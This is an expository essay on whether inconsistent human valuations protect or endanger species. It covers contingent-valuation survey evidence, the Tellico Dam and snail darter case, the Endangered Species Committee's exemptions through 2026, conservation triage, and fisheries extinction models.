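People who consistently refuse to trade biodiversity for other goods seem to be rarer than the first surveys suggested. Veisten, Navrud and Valen (2006), in *Lexicographic preference in biodiversity valuation*, compared respondents' attitudes with what they said they would pay for biodiversity and what they actually paid. Very few respondents both stated a high preference for preserving biodiversity and were clearly reluctant to trade it. Those few said they would pay more than the comparison group, and they actually did pay more.

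A person who gives species strict lexical priority might give everything they could spare, or nothing in protest. Paying somewhat more than other people suggests a high but limited valuation, which is how Veisten and colleagues interpret the result. This counts against step 2, at least for this group. Step 2 claims that conservation doesn't depend on settled views of a species' worth, but a high valuation that people back with their own money is that kind of view. A limited valuation still protects species less than an absolute one, because a valuable enough mine can outweigh it.

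The psychologist Jonathan Baron has studied such refusals as expressions of *protected values*, values that people say they would not trade for anything, especially money. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner asked people to think of cases in which the benefits of breaking their own rule would be great enough to justify it. People who did so were less likely to keep calling the value absolute. Many also accepted a trade-off when the harm was small or unlikely enough compared with the benefit.

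This comes closer than most surveys to the test step 2 needs. The participants weakened their rule after comparing it with their other beliefs, without learning any new facts about the world. Someone who says that no species should ever die out might think of the parasite that causes malaria and make an exception. Some species would therefore lose the protection of an unqualified rule if people became more consistent. But people who will consider an offer don't necessarily accept it, and the counterexample may itself concern conservation. If a beetle's last meadow were the only possible site for a reserve that would save ten other species, giving up the absolute rule would save nine species on balance.

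Some refusals are probably just a way of getting through a difficult questionnaire. In *Lexicographic Preferences in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa (2006) gave 600 Irish adults a series of choices between schemes to improve wildlife habitats, rivers and lakes, hedgerows and pastures. Each scheme would add between €15 and €80 a year to the respondent's taxes, and doing nothing was free. The researchers asked the 564 people who chose a scheme at least once which features they had considered. About a fifth had considered only one, most often rivers and lakes. Cost was ignored by 173 people, more than any other feature.

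If those 173 people would have found some of the schemes too expensive on reflection, paying attention to cost would lower protection, as predicted in step 2. But 127 people ignored wildlife habitats in the same way, and considering habitats carefully could only increase their support for wildlife. Ignoring a feature is also coherent for someone who doesn't care about it, and a €15 tax may be too small for some people to care about.

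The effect of inconsistent answers on a survey's estimates seems to vary. In a survey on forest recreation, *Preferences, rational choices and economic valuation* reports that estimated payments from "irrational" respondents did not differ significantly from those of the whole sample. *Analysis of choice inconsistencies in on-line choice experiments*, by contrast, describes violations of the standard assumptions as frequent and as affecting the estimates. Neither study made anyone more consistent. But if inconsistent people were the ones who wanted to protect nature, one would expect their payments to be higher than other people's, and the forest survey found no significant sign of this.

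### Two prices for one wood

Someone might pay at most £50 to keep a wood but demand £500 for letting it go. Part of this gap can be coherent, because people's wealth limits what they can pay but not what they can demand in compensation. When the gap is still wide for sums that are small compared with a person's income, the usual explanation is loss aversion, meaning that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. They then value the wood differently depending on whether the question describes it as a gain or a loss.

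To become consistent, the person would have to settle on £50, £500 or a figure in between. They would refuse most offers for the wood at £500, but few at £50. They could decide that £50 was too little just as reasonably as that £500 was too much, so consistency would not necessarily reduce protection. Anyone who regards the hesitation about selling as the irrational part will still expect it to.

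Official practice has favoured the lower figure. *Ethical Motives and Charitable Contributions in Contingent Valuation* (Spash, 2000) describes the expert panel that the US government convened after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The panel accepted that compensation was the theoretically correct measure of damage but recommended asking people what they would pay, because this gives a more conservative estimate. Spash objects that agencies prefer small numbers because large ones would imply dramatic changes in policy. If so, agencies choose the lower figure because it serves their interests, not because consistency requires it.

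Many respondents may have had no price in mind before the survey. When Spash and Hanley asked people in the street what the word "biodiversity" suggested to them, the most common replies were "don't know", "haven't a clue" and "nothing", and 71% were totally unfamiliar with the official definition. Spash and Hanley argue that the information in a survey then helps to form preferences instead of informing existing ones. Hanley, Spash and Walker later found, in *Problems in valuing the benefits of biodiversity protection* (1995), that people offered more for biodiversity the more they were told about it.

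The test for step 2 holds people's knowledge fixed, but someone with no settled preference has to base an answer on something. In this study, the material people relied on raised the stated value of nature, but a pamphlet about ticks and falling branches might have lowered it.

### 2,000 birds or 200,000

The best-known evidence of incoherence about wildlife comes from a study that Exxon funded. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, the company expected the authorities to use contingent valuation to put a price on the damage, so it hired researchers to examine the method. The researchers say Exxon did not influence their choice of topics or how they did the work. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports on 1,205 questionnaires about migratory waterfowl, collected in 1991 at two shopping malls in and near Atlanta.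 The questionnaires explained that ducks and other birds were dying in ponds of waste oil in the Central Flyway, a migration route far from Atlanta, and that the government could require owners to cover the ponds with wire nets. Respondents stated the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to prevent the deaths.

The three versions differed only in the number of birds. The figures below exclude answers the researchers considered invalid, which left 281 to 288 people in each group.

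| Deaths prevented each year | Share of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl, as described to respondents | Median payment | Mean payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | $25 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | $25 | $78 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | about 2% | $25 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

When the number of birds was a hundred times larger, the average answer rose by a tenth from $80, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The answers varied so much that the true difference could be as large as about $37, but even that is less than half of $80.

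No household gave three answers, and none of the figures is incoherent by itself. A utility function could also fit all three figures if it assigned great value to preventing the first 2,000 deaths and almost none to preventing the next 198,000. Carson (1997) defends the method in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, and points out that economic theory does not rule out a preference that stops responding to further increases. Spash reports, however, that the US panel considered a fall to zero in what people would pay for additional protection "hard to explain as the expression of a consistent, rational set of choices".

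Other explanations are less peculiar. During early tests, Desvousges and colleagues found that many people were guessing what a programme would cost instead of considering what it was worth to them, and changed the wording to discourage this. If some respondents still guessed the cost, their answers had little reason to rise with the number of birds, because all three versions offered the same nets on the same kind of ponds. Others may have cared about the survival of the flocks, which none of the three death tolls seemed to threaten. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people treat such questions as appeals for charity and give a customary amount to a good cause. A person who wants the satisfaction of having helped is coherent, but is paying partly for that satisfaction and not only for the birds.

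Carson accepts that surveys can produce answers that barely change with the quantity protected, and blames poor survey design. Suppose one group reads that buying a habitat will save five endangered species, and another reads that it will save two. The second group may reasonably conclude that the other three will benefit as well, and offer the same amount. Respondents may also doubt that a scheme will work, or take a vaguely described marsh as a symbol of nature in general. Carson also re-examines a famous earlier example, in which Toronto residents supposedly offered only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. Carson reads the original graph as showing a difference of about 50%, and notes that nobody had published a statistical test of the claim. By then there were more than 30 tests with separate groups of respondents, and Carson argues that they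 don't support the view that people are generally insensitive to quantity.

Later work partly supports the defenders. *Identifying the scope effect on a meta-analysis of biodiversity valuation studies* (Ojea and Loureiro, 2011) reviewed biodiversity surveys and found that payments respond overall to the amount of biodiversity on offer, although the result depends on how researchers measure the change. Whitehead and colleagues also repeated comparisons between groups from their 120 data sets and found that some statistical methods of estimating payments were more likely than others to detect a difference.

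The argument then moved from whether payments rise to whether they rise enough. Critics accepted that one large study had found a statistically significant increase but called it too small. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that the critics had misinterpreted the study. A stricter test asks whether the amounts people will pay for the parts of a programme add up to what they will pay for the whole. Adding up separate answers would be unfair, because someone who has already paid for one marsh has less money left and may want a second marsh less. The question about each part therefore has to assume that the person already has the others and has paid for them. The two sides were still disputing how to perform this test when Whitehead (2024) answered a further round of criticism.

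If the flat answers do reflect how some people think, that way of thinking doesn't favour restraint in general. On the averages in the table, if a company's ponds already kill 2,000 birds a year, killing another 198,000 would add only $8 to each household's loss. Counting the first deaths heavily and the rest hardly at all might stop a company from opening its first pond, but it would not stop an established one from expanding.

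A household could make a flat answer proportional in very different ways. If it kept to 4 cents a bird, it would have to pay $8,000 a year for the 200,000, which few households could afford. If it kept to $88 for the 200,000, it would pay 88 cents for the 2,000. It could also keep spending $80 on birds but choose projects by how many birds they save. Suppose one project saves one bird per dollar and another saves 100. A household that ignores numbers and gives $40 to each saves 4,040 birds. Giving the whole $80 to the second project saves 8,000, but the first project closes, and any species that depended on it is worse off.

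### Large animals first

Spending by governments and charities shows a similar pattern. In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996), the economists Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman compared US government spending on different endangered species. An animal's size, and whether people regard it as a higher form of life, explained the spending better than its risk of extinction did.

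People can consistently prefer eagles to snails, just as they can prefer apples to pears. Officials who favor large animals in conservation spending, or the voters who support them, are inconsistent only if they also say the money is meant to prevent as many extinctions as possible. They could then become consistent by moving money from large animals to threatened mussels and snails, or by admitting that they mainly wanted to save large animals. Consistency alone would not give them a reason to spend less on conservation.

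The total might still fall if the public pays for conservation mostly because it likes eagles, but appeal isn't the only thing that affects what people offer. *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species* (2008), a meta-analysis of surveys, found that the amounts people say they would pay also depend significantly on whether they value a species for its uses as well as for its existence. A coherent person who cared only about uses would let a useless snail die out, but one who also valued conservation would pay something to save it, and might pay more after noticing how little of the money had gone to it.

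## What happens to species when governments weigh them against other goals?

A survey respondent can say that a wood is beyond price and still offer £8 for it, but a government deciding whether to open or abandon a dam has to act on a single answer. If inconsistent values protect species, species should do worse when officials have to set out the costs and benefits and compare them. Between 1973 and 1979, one small fish in the United States was the subject of an absolute legal ban, a formal comparison of costs and benefits, and a clause in a spending bill, so its case shows which of these protected it.

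### A fish and a nearly finished dam

In 1967 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. The reservoir would cover 16,500 acres, much of it good farmland. TVA expected it to attract development to the shoreline, control floods and generate enough extra electricity to heat 20,000 homes. In August 1973 the zoologist David Etnier found an unknown three-inch fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood. Four months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act.

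A 1966 law required federal agencies to preserve the habitat of threatened species only as far as was practicable and consistent with their main purposes. Congress removed similar qualifications from early drafts of the 1973 act. The final text required every federal agency to ensure that its actions did not jeopardize an endangered species or destroy its critical habitat, with no exception for cost. Congress's reasons were partly selfish. A House committee called the value of this genetic heritage "incalculable", partly because an unstudied plant might contain a cure for cancer.

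The government listed the snail darter as endangered in October 1975, when the dam was 70 to 80% complete, and opponents sued. The trial judge agreed that closing the gates would probably doom the fish but refused to stop the project. TVA had already spent $78 million, of which about $53 million would be lost. An appeals court reversed the decision in January 1977, reasoning that losing a species harms society equally whether a dam is 50% or 90% complete.

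In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the appeals court by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost", and that judges had no authority to make "fine utilitarian calculations" about whether one fish was worth $100 million. The Court therefore enforced a lexical priority, in which saving a species comes before any sum of money, much like that of the survey respondents who refuse to trade wildlife for money. Because the Court did not weigh the fish against the dam, the dam's gates stayed open.

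Congress had voted money for Tellico every year. In 1977 it provided funds to finish the project and $2 million more to move the darter and other endangered species out of the way of TVA's dams. The Court's account suggests that much of Congress's apparent incoherence in forbidding the dam while paying for it came from a disagreement between committees and a mistaken reading of the law. The spending committees believed that the act, which other committees had written, did not apply to projects so far advanced, and TVA had assured them that its efforts to move the fish were going well. The darter would still have lost its habitat if the spending committees had prevailed.

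### What the committee weighed

In November 1978, Congress changed the law to create the Endangered Species Committee, soon nicknamed the God Squad, which can exempt a project from the ban on jeopardizing species. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)* (2017) describes the procedure. The members are six senior federal officials and a representative of each affected state. If several states are affected, their representatives share one vote. An exemption needs five votes, and the committee must find that the project has no reasonable and prudent alternative, that its benefits "clearly outweigh" those of any course that would conserve the species, and that the project is in the public interest.

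This change replaced an absolute priority with a heavy but limited weight, the recommended repair under expected utility theory. If the absolute rule had been the darter's only protection, the fish should then have lost. Congress even tilted the first case against the fish by making Tellico exempt automatically if the committee did not decide by 8 February 1979.

The committee's staff compared the reservoir with TVA's main alternative, which was to remove the earth section of the dam, let the river run, and develop the valley for farming and recreation. The Department of the Interior (1979) published the staff's estimates with the transcript of the meeting.

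| Plan | Yearly benefits | Yearly costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the reservoir | $6.5 million | $7.2 million | −$0.7 million |
| Develop the river valley | $5.1 million | $6.2 million | −$1.1 million |

The costs do not include the money TVA had already spent. GAO's *Costs, Alternatives, and Benefits of the Tellico Water Resources Project* (1977), a report by Congress's auditors, put the amount committed by January 1977 at about $103 million, with $13 million to $19 million still needed. No later decision could recover the $103 million, so it gave no reason to prefer either plan, though the trial judge had counted it in the dam's favour. The dam's being nearly complete mattered only because it made finishing cheap, and the staff's figures already reflected that.

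The costs include about $4 million a year for the land, roughly what it would have been worth in private hands. If the land is treated as free, both plans show a profit of about $3 million a year. Counting everything the reservoir would use up, including farmland that had nothing to do with the fish, showed that the project was a poor investment.

On 23 January 1979 Charles Schultze, chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told the committee that the project was 95% complete and that the cost of finishing it would alone exceed the benefits. He also pointed out that the government could sell the land, worth about $40 million. The staff calculated that a sale would break even, excluding the cost of removing the earth dam and completing the roads. William Willis, who represented Tennessee, had averaged TVA's ranges of benefits and found slightly higher benefits for the river.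 The committee unanimously refused the exemption.

In the staff's table, the reservoir is still $0.4 million a year better than the river plan. The committee could have reached the opposite result by treating everything without a price as worthless. But the staff also listed losses they could not measure: the darter, more than 200 sites of Native American occupation, historic Cherokee towns, and the fishing and wildlife that the reservoir would displace. They listed the reservoir's appeal as a lake as an unpriced gain. The river plan would come out ahead if the unpriced losses exceeded the unpriced gains by only $0.4 million a year. The legal test also made the dam harder to justify, because a narrow advantage would not "clearly outweigh" the alternative.

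Cecil Andrus, the secretary of the interior and chairman of the committee, said afterwards, "I hate to see the snail darter get the credit" for stopping a bad investment. Tellico is therefore limited evidence of how much officials valued the fish. It is still evidence against the idea that careful comparison removes restraint, because the officials who compared the options most thoroughly left the river alone. If the reservoir's benefits had been $10 million a year, though, the river plan would have needed $3.9 million in unpriced benefits just to match the dam. The absolute rule would have protected the darter even then.

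### Congress overrules the committee

Supporters of the dam took the question back to Congress. On 18 June 1979, Representative John Duncan of Tennessee proposed amending the annual energy and water spending bill to exempt Tellico from the Endangered Species Act and all other laws. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House accepted the amendment by voice vote with little discussion. The Senate voted 53 to 45 in July to remove the amendment, but accepted it in September by 48 to 44. President Carter signed the bill with regret, and workers closed the dam's gates on 29 November.

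The dam's side gained three votes between July and September, and at most two senators had missed the July vote, so at least one senator must have changed sides. That need not have been incoherent, because the September vote was on a compromise between the two houses over a larger bill, and a senator who disliked the dam might have wanted to settle the rest of the bill. A senator with no strong view of the dam or the fish could also have traded the vote for a colleague's support on something else. Tennessee's members of Congress had long wanted the dam, and the people who would gain from building it were easier to organize than the taxpayers who would pay for it.

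Whatever each senator's reasons, Congress did not answer the committee's economic case. The decision that destroyed the darter's home involved less comparison of costs and benefits than any other. It also settled the matter, because Congress could reopen the question after every refusal but could not easily undo a flooded valley. This gives step 2 little support, although it doesn't show what a perfectly consistent Congress would have done. Such a Congress might have kept its promise to save species at any cost, or it might have decided in 1973 that the promise did not cover three-inch fish.

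### What became of the fish

TVA had been moving snail darters to the nearby Hiwassee River. In January 1979 its biologists thought that enough fish lived there to secure the species, but the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1979) reported that its own biologists were not convinced. The species did survive, although the population in the flooded stretch of the Little Tennessee was lost. By July 1984 biologists had found small populations at nine places in the Tennessee River watershed, and the service changed the fish's status from endangered to threatened. It removed the fish from the list in 2022.

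Congress could not know that the fish would survive when it approved the override, so this outcome doesn't make the override a good decision. The committee's staff had warned that transplanting the fish might fail, or might succeed but leave a population genetically different from the original.

*Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon*, published in *Current Biology* in 2025, concluded that the snail darter is a population of the stargazing darter, which scientists first described in 1886, rather than a distinct species.

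Near has also said the fish is probably the most famous case of people deciding that a species should be distinct because of what that would mean for conservation. Montana Public Radio reports that Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who argued for the fish, objected to the suggestion that Etnier had distorted the science to stop a dam. The finding about the fish's ancestry doesn't show whether he did, since a biologist can misclassify a fish in good faith.

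The new classification might not have changed the court case. Legal Planet's *What is a species* (2025) explains that the act can also protect a subspecies or a distinct population, and that the researchers do not say whether the snail darter would qualify as either. If it did, the Supreme Court would have reached the same result.

The finding does matter, however, to anyone weighing costs and benefits. The committee's staff had written that the fish's aesthetic and scientific value came mainly from its distinctness. Someone who valued it for that reason should value it less on learning that it has close relatives elsewhere, though the reservoir would still have lost money. Under an absolute rule, by contrast, a fish gets complete protection if it falls within a protected category and none if it falls just outside.

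### The committee's record

The committee has rarely had to decide a case. Federal agencies normally consult government biologists about projects that may harm listed species, and the biologists suggest changes that let the work go ahead. Andrus told the 1979 meeting that more than 5,000 such consultations had ended without needing an exemption, except for the one or two cases before the committee. The Congressional Research Service counts six applications up to January 2017. The government added another case in 2026 without an ordinary application.

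| Project | Main species at risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming | Whooping crane | Exempted in 1979, with conditions |
| Tellico Dam, Tennessee | Snail darter | Refused in 1979; Congress then overrode the refusal |
| Oil refinery at Eastport, Maine | Bald eagle, whales | Application filed in 1979; no decision |
| Barge dock at Mound City, Illinois | Orange-footed pearly mussel | Application filed in 1985 and later withdrawn |
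| Dredging of Alligator Pass, Florida | Manatee | Application filed and withdrawn in 1986 |
| 44 timber sales, Oregon | Northern spotted owl | 13 exempted in 1992 and 31 refused; the agency later withdrew the 13 |
| Oil and gas operations, Gulf of Mexico | Rice's whale | Exempted in 2026 on grounds of national security |

The Grayrocks exemption came with protections for the cranes. The dam would supply cooling water for a coal-fired power station, but it threatened to reduce the flow of the Platte River, where the birds rest on migration. Only about 115 survived in the wild, according to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979). Before the committee met, the builders had settled a lawsuit by agreeing to limit their water use, release water at certain times of year and pay $7.5 million into a trust fund for the cranes'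 habitat. The committee made the exemption conditional on these terms. The earlier court injunction had given the builders a strong reason to offer them, so the strict law contributed to the settlement that the committee confirmed when it weighed the dam against the cranes.

In the timber case, the committee granted only part of the request. Government biologists had objected to 52 sales of old forest that the northern spotted owl needed, and the Bureau of Land Management asked for exemptions for 44. The committee refused 11 because they had reasonable alternatives, 12 because they lay in habitat or conservation areas important to the owl's recovery, and 8 because they lacked regional significance. It exempted the other 13 by five votes to two and required measures to reduce the harm. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the decision was political and not scientific. The bureau withdrew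 its request in 1993 and later dropped the sales. The committee's weighing reduced the owl's legal protection, but it also upheld the ban for more than two-thirds of the sales.

### The Gulf exemption of 2026

On 31 March 2026 the committee met for the first time since 1992 and exempted the federal oil and gas programme in the Gulf of Mexico. In 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service had concluded that the programme was likely to jeopardize the Rice's whale, mainly because ships might hit it. Government biologists estimate that only 51 of the whales remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). The service had also identified an alternative that would allow drilling to continue, centred on developing technology to reduce collisions. Oil and gas companies had been following the alternative's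 requirements.

The committee can ordinarily grant an exemption only if no reasonable alternative exists. But under a separate clause of the act, the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the secretary of defense finds one necessary for national security. The secretary made that finding on 13 March, citing concern that lawsuits over the 2025 opinion might halt production, which would disrupt fuel supplies to military bases and benefit rivals such as Iran and Russia. The Congressional Research Service's *ESA "God Squad" Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) reports that the members, who voted unanimously for the exemption, generally believed they had no discretion to refuse.

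The committee therefore did not have to compare the whale's survival with the value of the oil. In 1973 Congress gave species absolute priority over agencies' other purposes, and the security clause it added in 1978 gives a security finding the same priority over species. A government could apply either rule consistently, so consistency doesn't determine which side wins. The plaintiffs in Earthjustice's *Groups Sue Over Exemption of All Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* deny that protecting the whale conflicted with producing oil, pointing out that Gulf production had reached record levels with the protections in place. If they are right, even a government that cared far more about oil than about whales would have had little reason to abandon the protections.

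Environmental groups soon filed six lawsuits against the decision, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Environmental Groups Take Trump Administration’s ‘God Squad’ to Court*. One group had asked a district court in Washington to block the meeting, but the judge refused, finding that the court probably lacked jurisdiction. Defenders of Wildlife went directly to an appeals court in April, as Stevenson reported in *Another green group steps into ‘God Squad’ fight* (2026). In June the government asked the district court to dismiss the challenges before it, arguing that they belonged in an appeals court, according to Law360's *HEALTHY GULF et al v. BURGUM et al* (2026).

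The exemption has also affected older lawsuits. On 25 June a federal court dismissed a challenge to the biologists' analyses of Gulf drilling because the exemption had left the court nothing to decide, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). WORLD's *Court kills fourth lawsuit challenging Gulf oil drilling* (2026) reported another dismissal on 20 November.

The Trump administration has also proposed four rule changes that would make it easier to take economic issues into account when deciding whether and how to protect a species, according to National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026). Such rules could lead agencies to make comparisons like the one in 1979, which included the value of the land the dam would flood in the dam's costs. They could also lead agencies to count a developer's losses and leave out everything without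 a market price, which would make their decisions more favourable to development but no more consistent.

### Choosing which species to save

Governments also have to weigh species against one another, because their conservation budgets cannot pay for every recovery project. Conservation triage, named after the sorting of patients in emergency medicine, ranks projects by what they are likely to achieve for the money and leaves the lowest-ranked ones unfunded.

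Joseph, Maloney and Possingham (2009) developed such a method for New Zealand in *Optimal Allocation of Resources among Threatened Species*. Each project gets a score of W × B × S / C. W is the value placed on the species, which might be higher for one with no close relatives. B, the benefit, is how much the project would improve the species' chance of survival if it worked. S is the probability that it would work, and C is its cost. Managers fund projects in order of score, highest first, until the money runs out.

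The following illustrative example has four projects and a budget of $1 million. The scores are per $100,000 spent.

| Project | W | B | S | Cost | Score if all species count equally | Score with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | $800,000 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Snail | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | $300,000 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Shrub | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | $200,000 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Frog | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $400,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

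If all species count equally, the snail, shrub and frog get funding, at a total cost of $900,000. Their B × S values add up to 1.18, the number of extra species that managers can expect to save. If the parrot counts four times as much as any other species, it ranks first and takes $800,000. The snail ranks next but no longer fits the budget, so the remaining money goes to the shrub. Managers can then expect to save only 0.64 extra species, but they fund the parrot, which they value most.

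Joseph and colleagues found the same trade-off in 32 real projects. With the same budget, their method could fund 16 projects if it counted all species equally and 11 if it weighted them by value. Ranking by value alone or by degree of threat alone was inefficient and covered fewer species, because it ignored cost and the chance of success. A department that claims to want as many species as possible to survive, but always pays for the most endangered first, is working against its own aim. If its spending matched that aim, it would save more species with the same budget.

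Even the more economical ranking leaves half of the 32 projects unfunded. Jachowski and Kesler expressed the resulting unease in the title of a 2009 article, *Allowing extinction: are we ready to let species go?* The objection is that an official list with a funding cutoff makes extinction acceptable. A finance ministry could treat the species below the cutoff as already lost and never fund them, and a mining company could argue that a species the government has given up on should not block a mine. Both positions are harder to defend while the government still promises to save every species.

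Bottrill and colleagues, who had defended triage the year before, replied with *Finite conservation funds mean triage is unavoidable* (2009). A department that refuses to rank species still spends its money on some and not on others. Without a ranking, species die out because nobody got round to them, and the public has no way to ask whether the money could have done more. A published ranking also shows how many more projects a larger budget would pay for.

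The reply is convincing if the budget is fixed, but the objection is partly about whether it would stay fixed. A government that promises to save 32 species but pays for only 16 is inconsistent, and it can correct this by funding the rest or withdrawing the promise. The formula takes the budget as given, so it cannot be used to predict which the government will do. If the vague promise keeps voters and ministers paying, then some conservation does depend on inconsistency, and publishing the list could reduce conservation. But if publishing the list embarrasses ministers into paying more, the inconsistency was letting species die out.

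The mining company's argument is weaker because the company misreads the score. With equal weights, the parrot in the example comes last because its recovery is expensive and uncertain, not because it is counted as less valuable than the snail. That is a reason not to spend $800,000 on rescuing the parrot, but it doesn't justify letting someone cut down its last trees, since leaving them alone might cost very little. A consistent government would decide about the trees separately, weighing the value of the mine against whatever chance the parrot still had.

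## Does inconsistency save species or destroy them?

A mining company that wants the parrot's last trees can try again after each refusal, as the supporters of the Tellico Dam did, and one approval would be enough to lose the trees for good.

Suppose an agent has to decide fifty times whether to fell a forest, and favours the forest 95% of the time. If the decisions are independent, the forest survives all fifty with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. An agent that always acted on its general preference for the forest would still have it. The forest has the same 8% chance with an agent that prefers the timber on balance but is too muddled to act on that preference 95% of the time, so this agent's inconsistency would probably only delay the loss.

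The result depends heavily on each choice being independent of the others. If there is a 5% chance that the agent always chooses timber and a 95% chance that it never does, the forest has a 95% chance of surviving however often the question comes up. Institutions can also make lapses less dangerous. If three officials must all agree before anyone can fell the forest, and each independently favours keeping it 95% of the time, they will approve felling in one of every 8,000 decisions on average. The forest then has a 99.4% chance of surviving fifty decisions.

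A consistent agent also has a reason to wait before causing an irreversible loss. Suppose a tract of rainforest would earn $10 million in each of the next two decades as farmland. Left alone, it is worth $8 million in the first decade. In the second, it is worth $30 million if researchers find a useful plant there, which has a probability of 20%, and nothing if they don't. A planner who replaces this gamble with its average, $6 million, expects $20 million from clearing the forest now and $18 million from clearing it in ten years, and so clears it now. But in ten years the planner will know whether researchers have found the plant, and can keep the forest if they have and clear it if they haven't. Waiting is therefore worth 8 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10, or $22 million. Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, proves that planners who ignore the prospect of better information always err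 towards development, as long as the information doesn't come from the development itself. If these planners reasoned better, they would keep some forests they now clear, even with the same values.

### An owner who profits from extinction

A consistent agent may still prefer money to a species' survival. A 1962 study of the Pacific halibut fishery concluded that a private owner, however impatient, would never fish a stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that an owner could rationally fish a stock far below that level, even to extinction. Munro and Sumaila (2015) set out the reasoning in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*.

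Let x be the number of animals and K the most that their habitat can support. In the simplest model, called logistic growth, the population adds rx(1 − x/K) animals a year, where r is the growth rate when the population is small. Growth is greatest when x is K/2, because a smaller population has fewer parents and a larger one has less food for each animal.

Suppose that one owner controls all the animals, can catch them at negligible cost, and gets the same price for each however many go on sale. The owner can sell one more animal now and invest the money at a yearly return of d, the discount rate. Or the owner can leave the animal to breed, which raises the population's yearly growth by r(1 − 2x/K) of an animal. The owner sells as long as the first return is higher and stops when the two are equal:

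r(1 − 2x/K) = d, so x = (K/2)(1 − d/r).

If a whale population has K = 100,000 and r = 5%, and each whale sells for $10,000, an owner with d = 3% keeps 0.2K, or 20,000 whales. Keeping 20,000 instead of 50,000 lets the owner sell 30,000 whales for $300 million, which earns $9 million a year. The yearly catch falls from 1,250 whales to 800, which costs only $4.5 million a year. With d = 10%, the formula gives a negative number, so the owner keeps none. Selling the last 20,000 whales would raise $200 million, which would earn $20 million a year, while catching their surplus young would bring in $8 million a year.

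This owner is perfectly coherent. A constant discount rate never leads to a change of plan, and the owner's reasoning has no errors to correct. The whales die because they breed more slowly than money grows and the owner places no value on living whales.

Fisher changes this last assumption by adding a value for the living stock. Suppose the owner values each living whale at v dollars a year, perhaps because tourists pay to see it or because the owner has a conservation value. Sparing a whale now brings a return in young and a further return of v/p, where p is the price of a dead one. The owner stops selling when

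r(1 − 2x/K) + v/p = d.

If v is $700, v/p is 7%. With d = 10%, growth has to supply only the other 3%, so the owner again keeps 0.2K, or 20,000 whales. At $400 the two returns always add up to less than 10%, and the owner kills every whale. At $1,000 the owner keeps 50,000, and at $1,500 the owner never hunts. Because whales breed, a constant value per animal can lead the owner to keep a medium-sized herd, whereas in the earlier land example it led the agent to keep nothing. A threefold difference in v, from $500 to $1,500, separates extinction from complete protection, so errors in the surveys that economists use to estimate such values could determine whether a species survives.

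Whether an owner spares the whales depends as much on the price of their meat as on the owner's affection for them. If whale meat rose to $20,000 a head, $700 a year would be a return of only 3.5%, and an owner who cared about whales as much as before would kill them all. Rarity can help save a species or help destroy it. Fraser, Roberts and Brock (2023), in *The economics of species extinction*, describe a trade in rare wild birds in which collectors pay more as a species becomes scarcer, which encourages trappers to go after the last ones. They also describe a model by Bertram and Quaas in which extinction is never the best outcome once the value people place on the abundance of species is counted.

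The outcome also depends on whose values count. If a million people each value the whales a little, a whaling company receives none of that value and has no reason to count it. Munro and Sumaila expect a government to count it and to use a lower discount rate. The company and the government could therefore treat the same whales in opposite ways even if both were equally consistent.

### Small herds and expensive hunts

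In Clark's simplest model, the number of animals at the start doesn't affect how many the owner finally keeps. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1979) drops the assumption that benefits rise in proportion to the harvest. Without that assumption, when the owner's discount rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is the best policy only if the initial stock is small. Selling a large stock all at once would flood the market, so the owner has a reason to spread the sales out, and the animals keep breeding in the meantime.

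Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, found a second set of conditions, under which extinction can pay even at a low discount rate. The species must have a minimum viable population, below which deaths outnumber births. The stock must be only slightly above that minimum, and catching some of the animals must still be profitable once the stock falls below it.

Suppose a herd of whales dies out below 1,000. Above that, it grows each year by 10% of the excess, up to a maximum of 200 whales a year when the herd reaches 3,000. The owner's discount rate is 5%, half the growth rate. An owner who starts with 3,000 whales keeps the herd, because catching 200 a year forever is worth $40 million today and killing them all would bring in $30 million. An owner who starts with 1,010 whales would have to wait about 56 years for the herd to reach 3,000, which reduces the $40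 million to about $2.7 million in today's money. That owner earns more by killing all 1,010 at once for $10.1 million. The break-even point is just under 1,200 whales.

Cropper notes that a stock may be this small because of earlier uncontrolled hunting. A consistent owner who takes over late may therefore kill off a herd that quarrelling users had depleted, though the same owner would have kept the herd if given control earlier.

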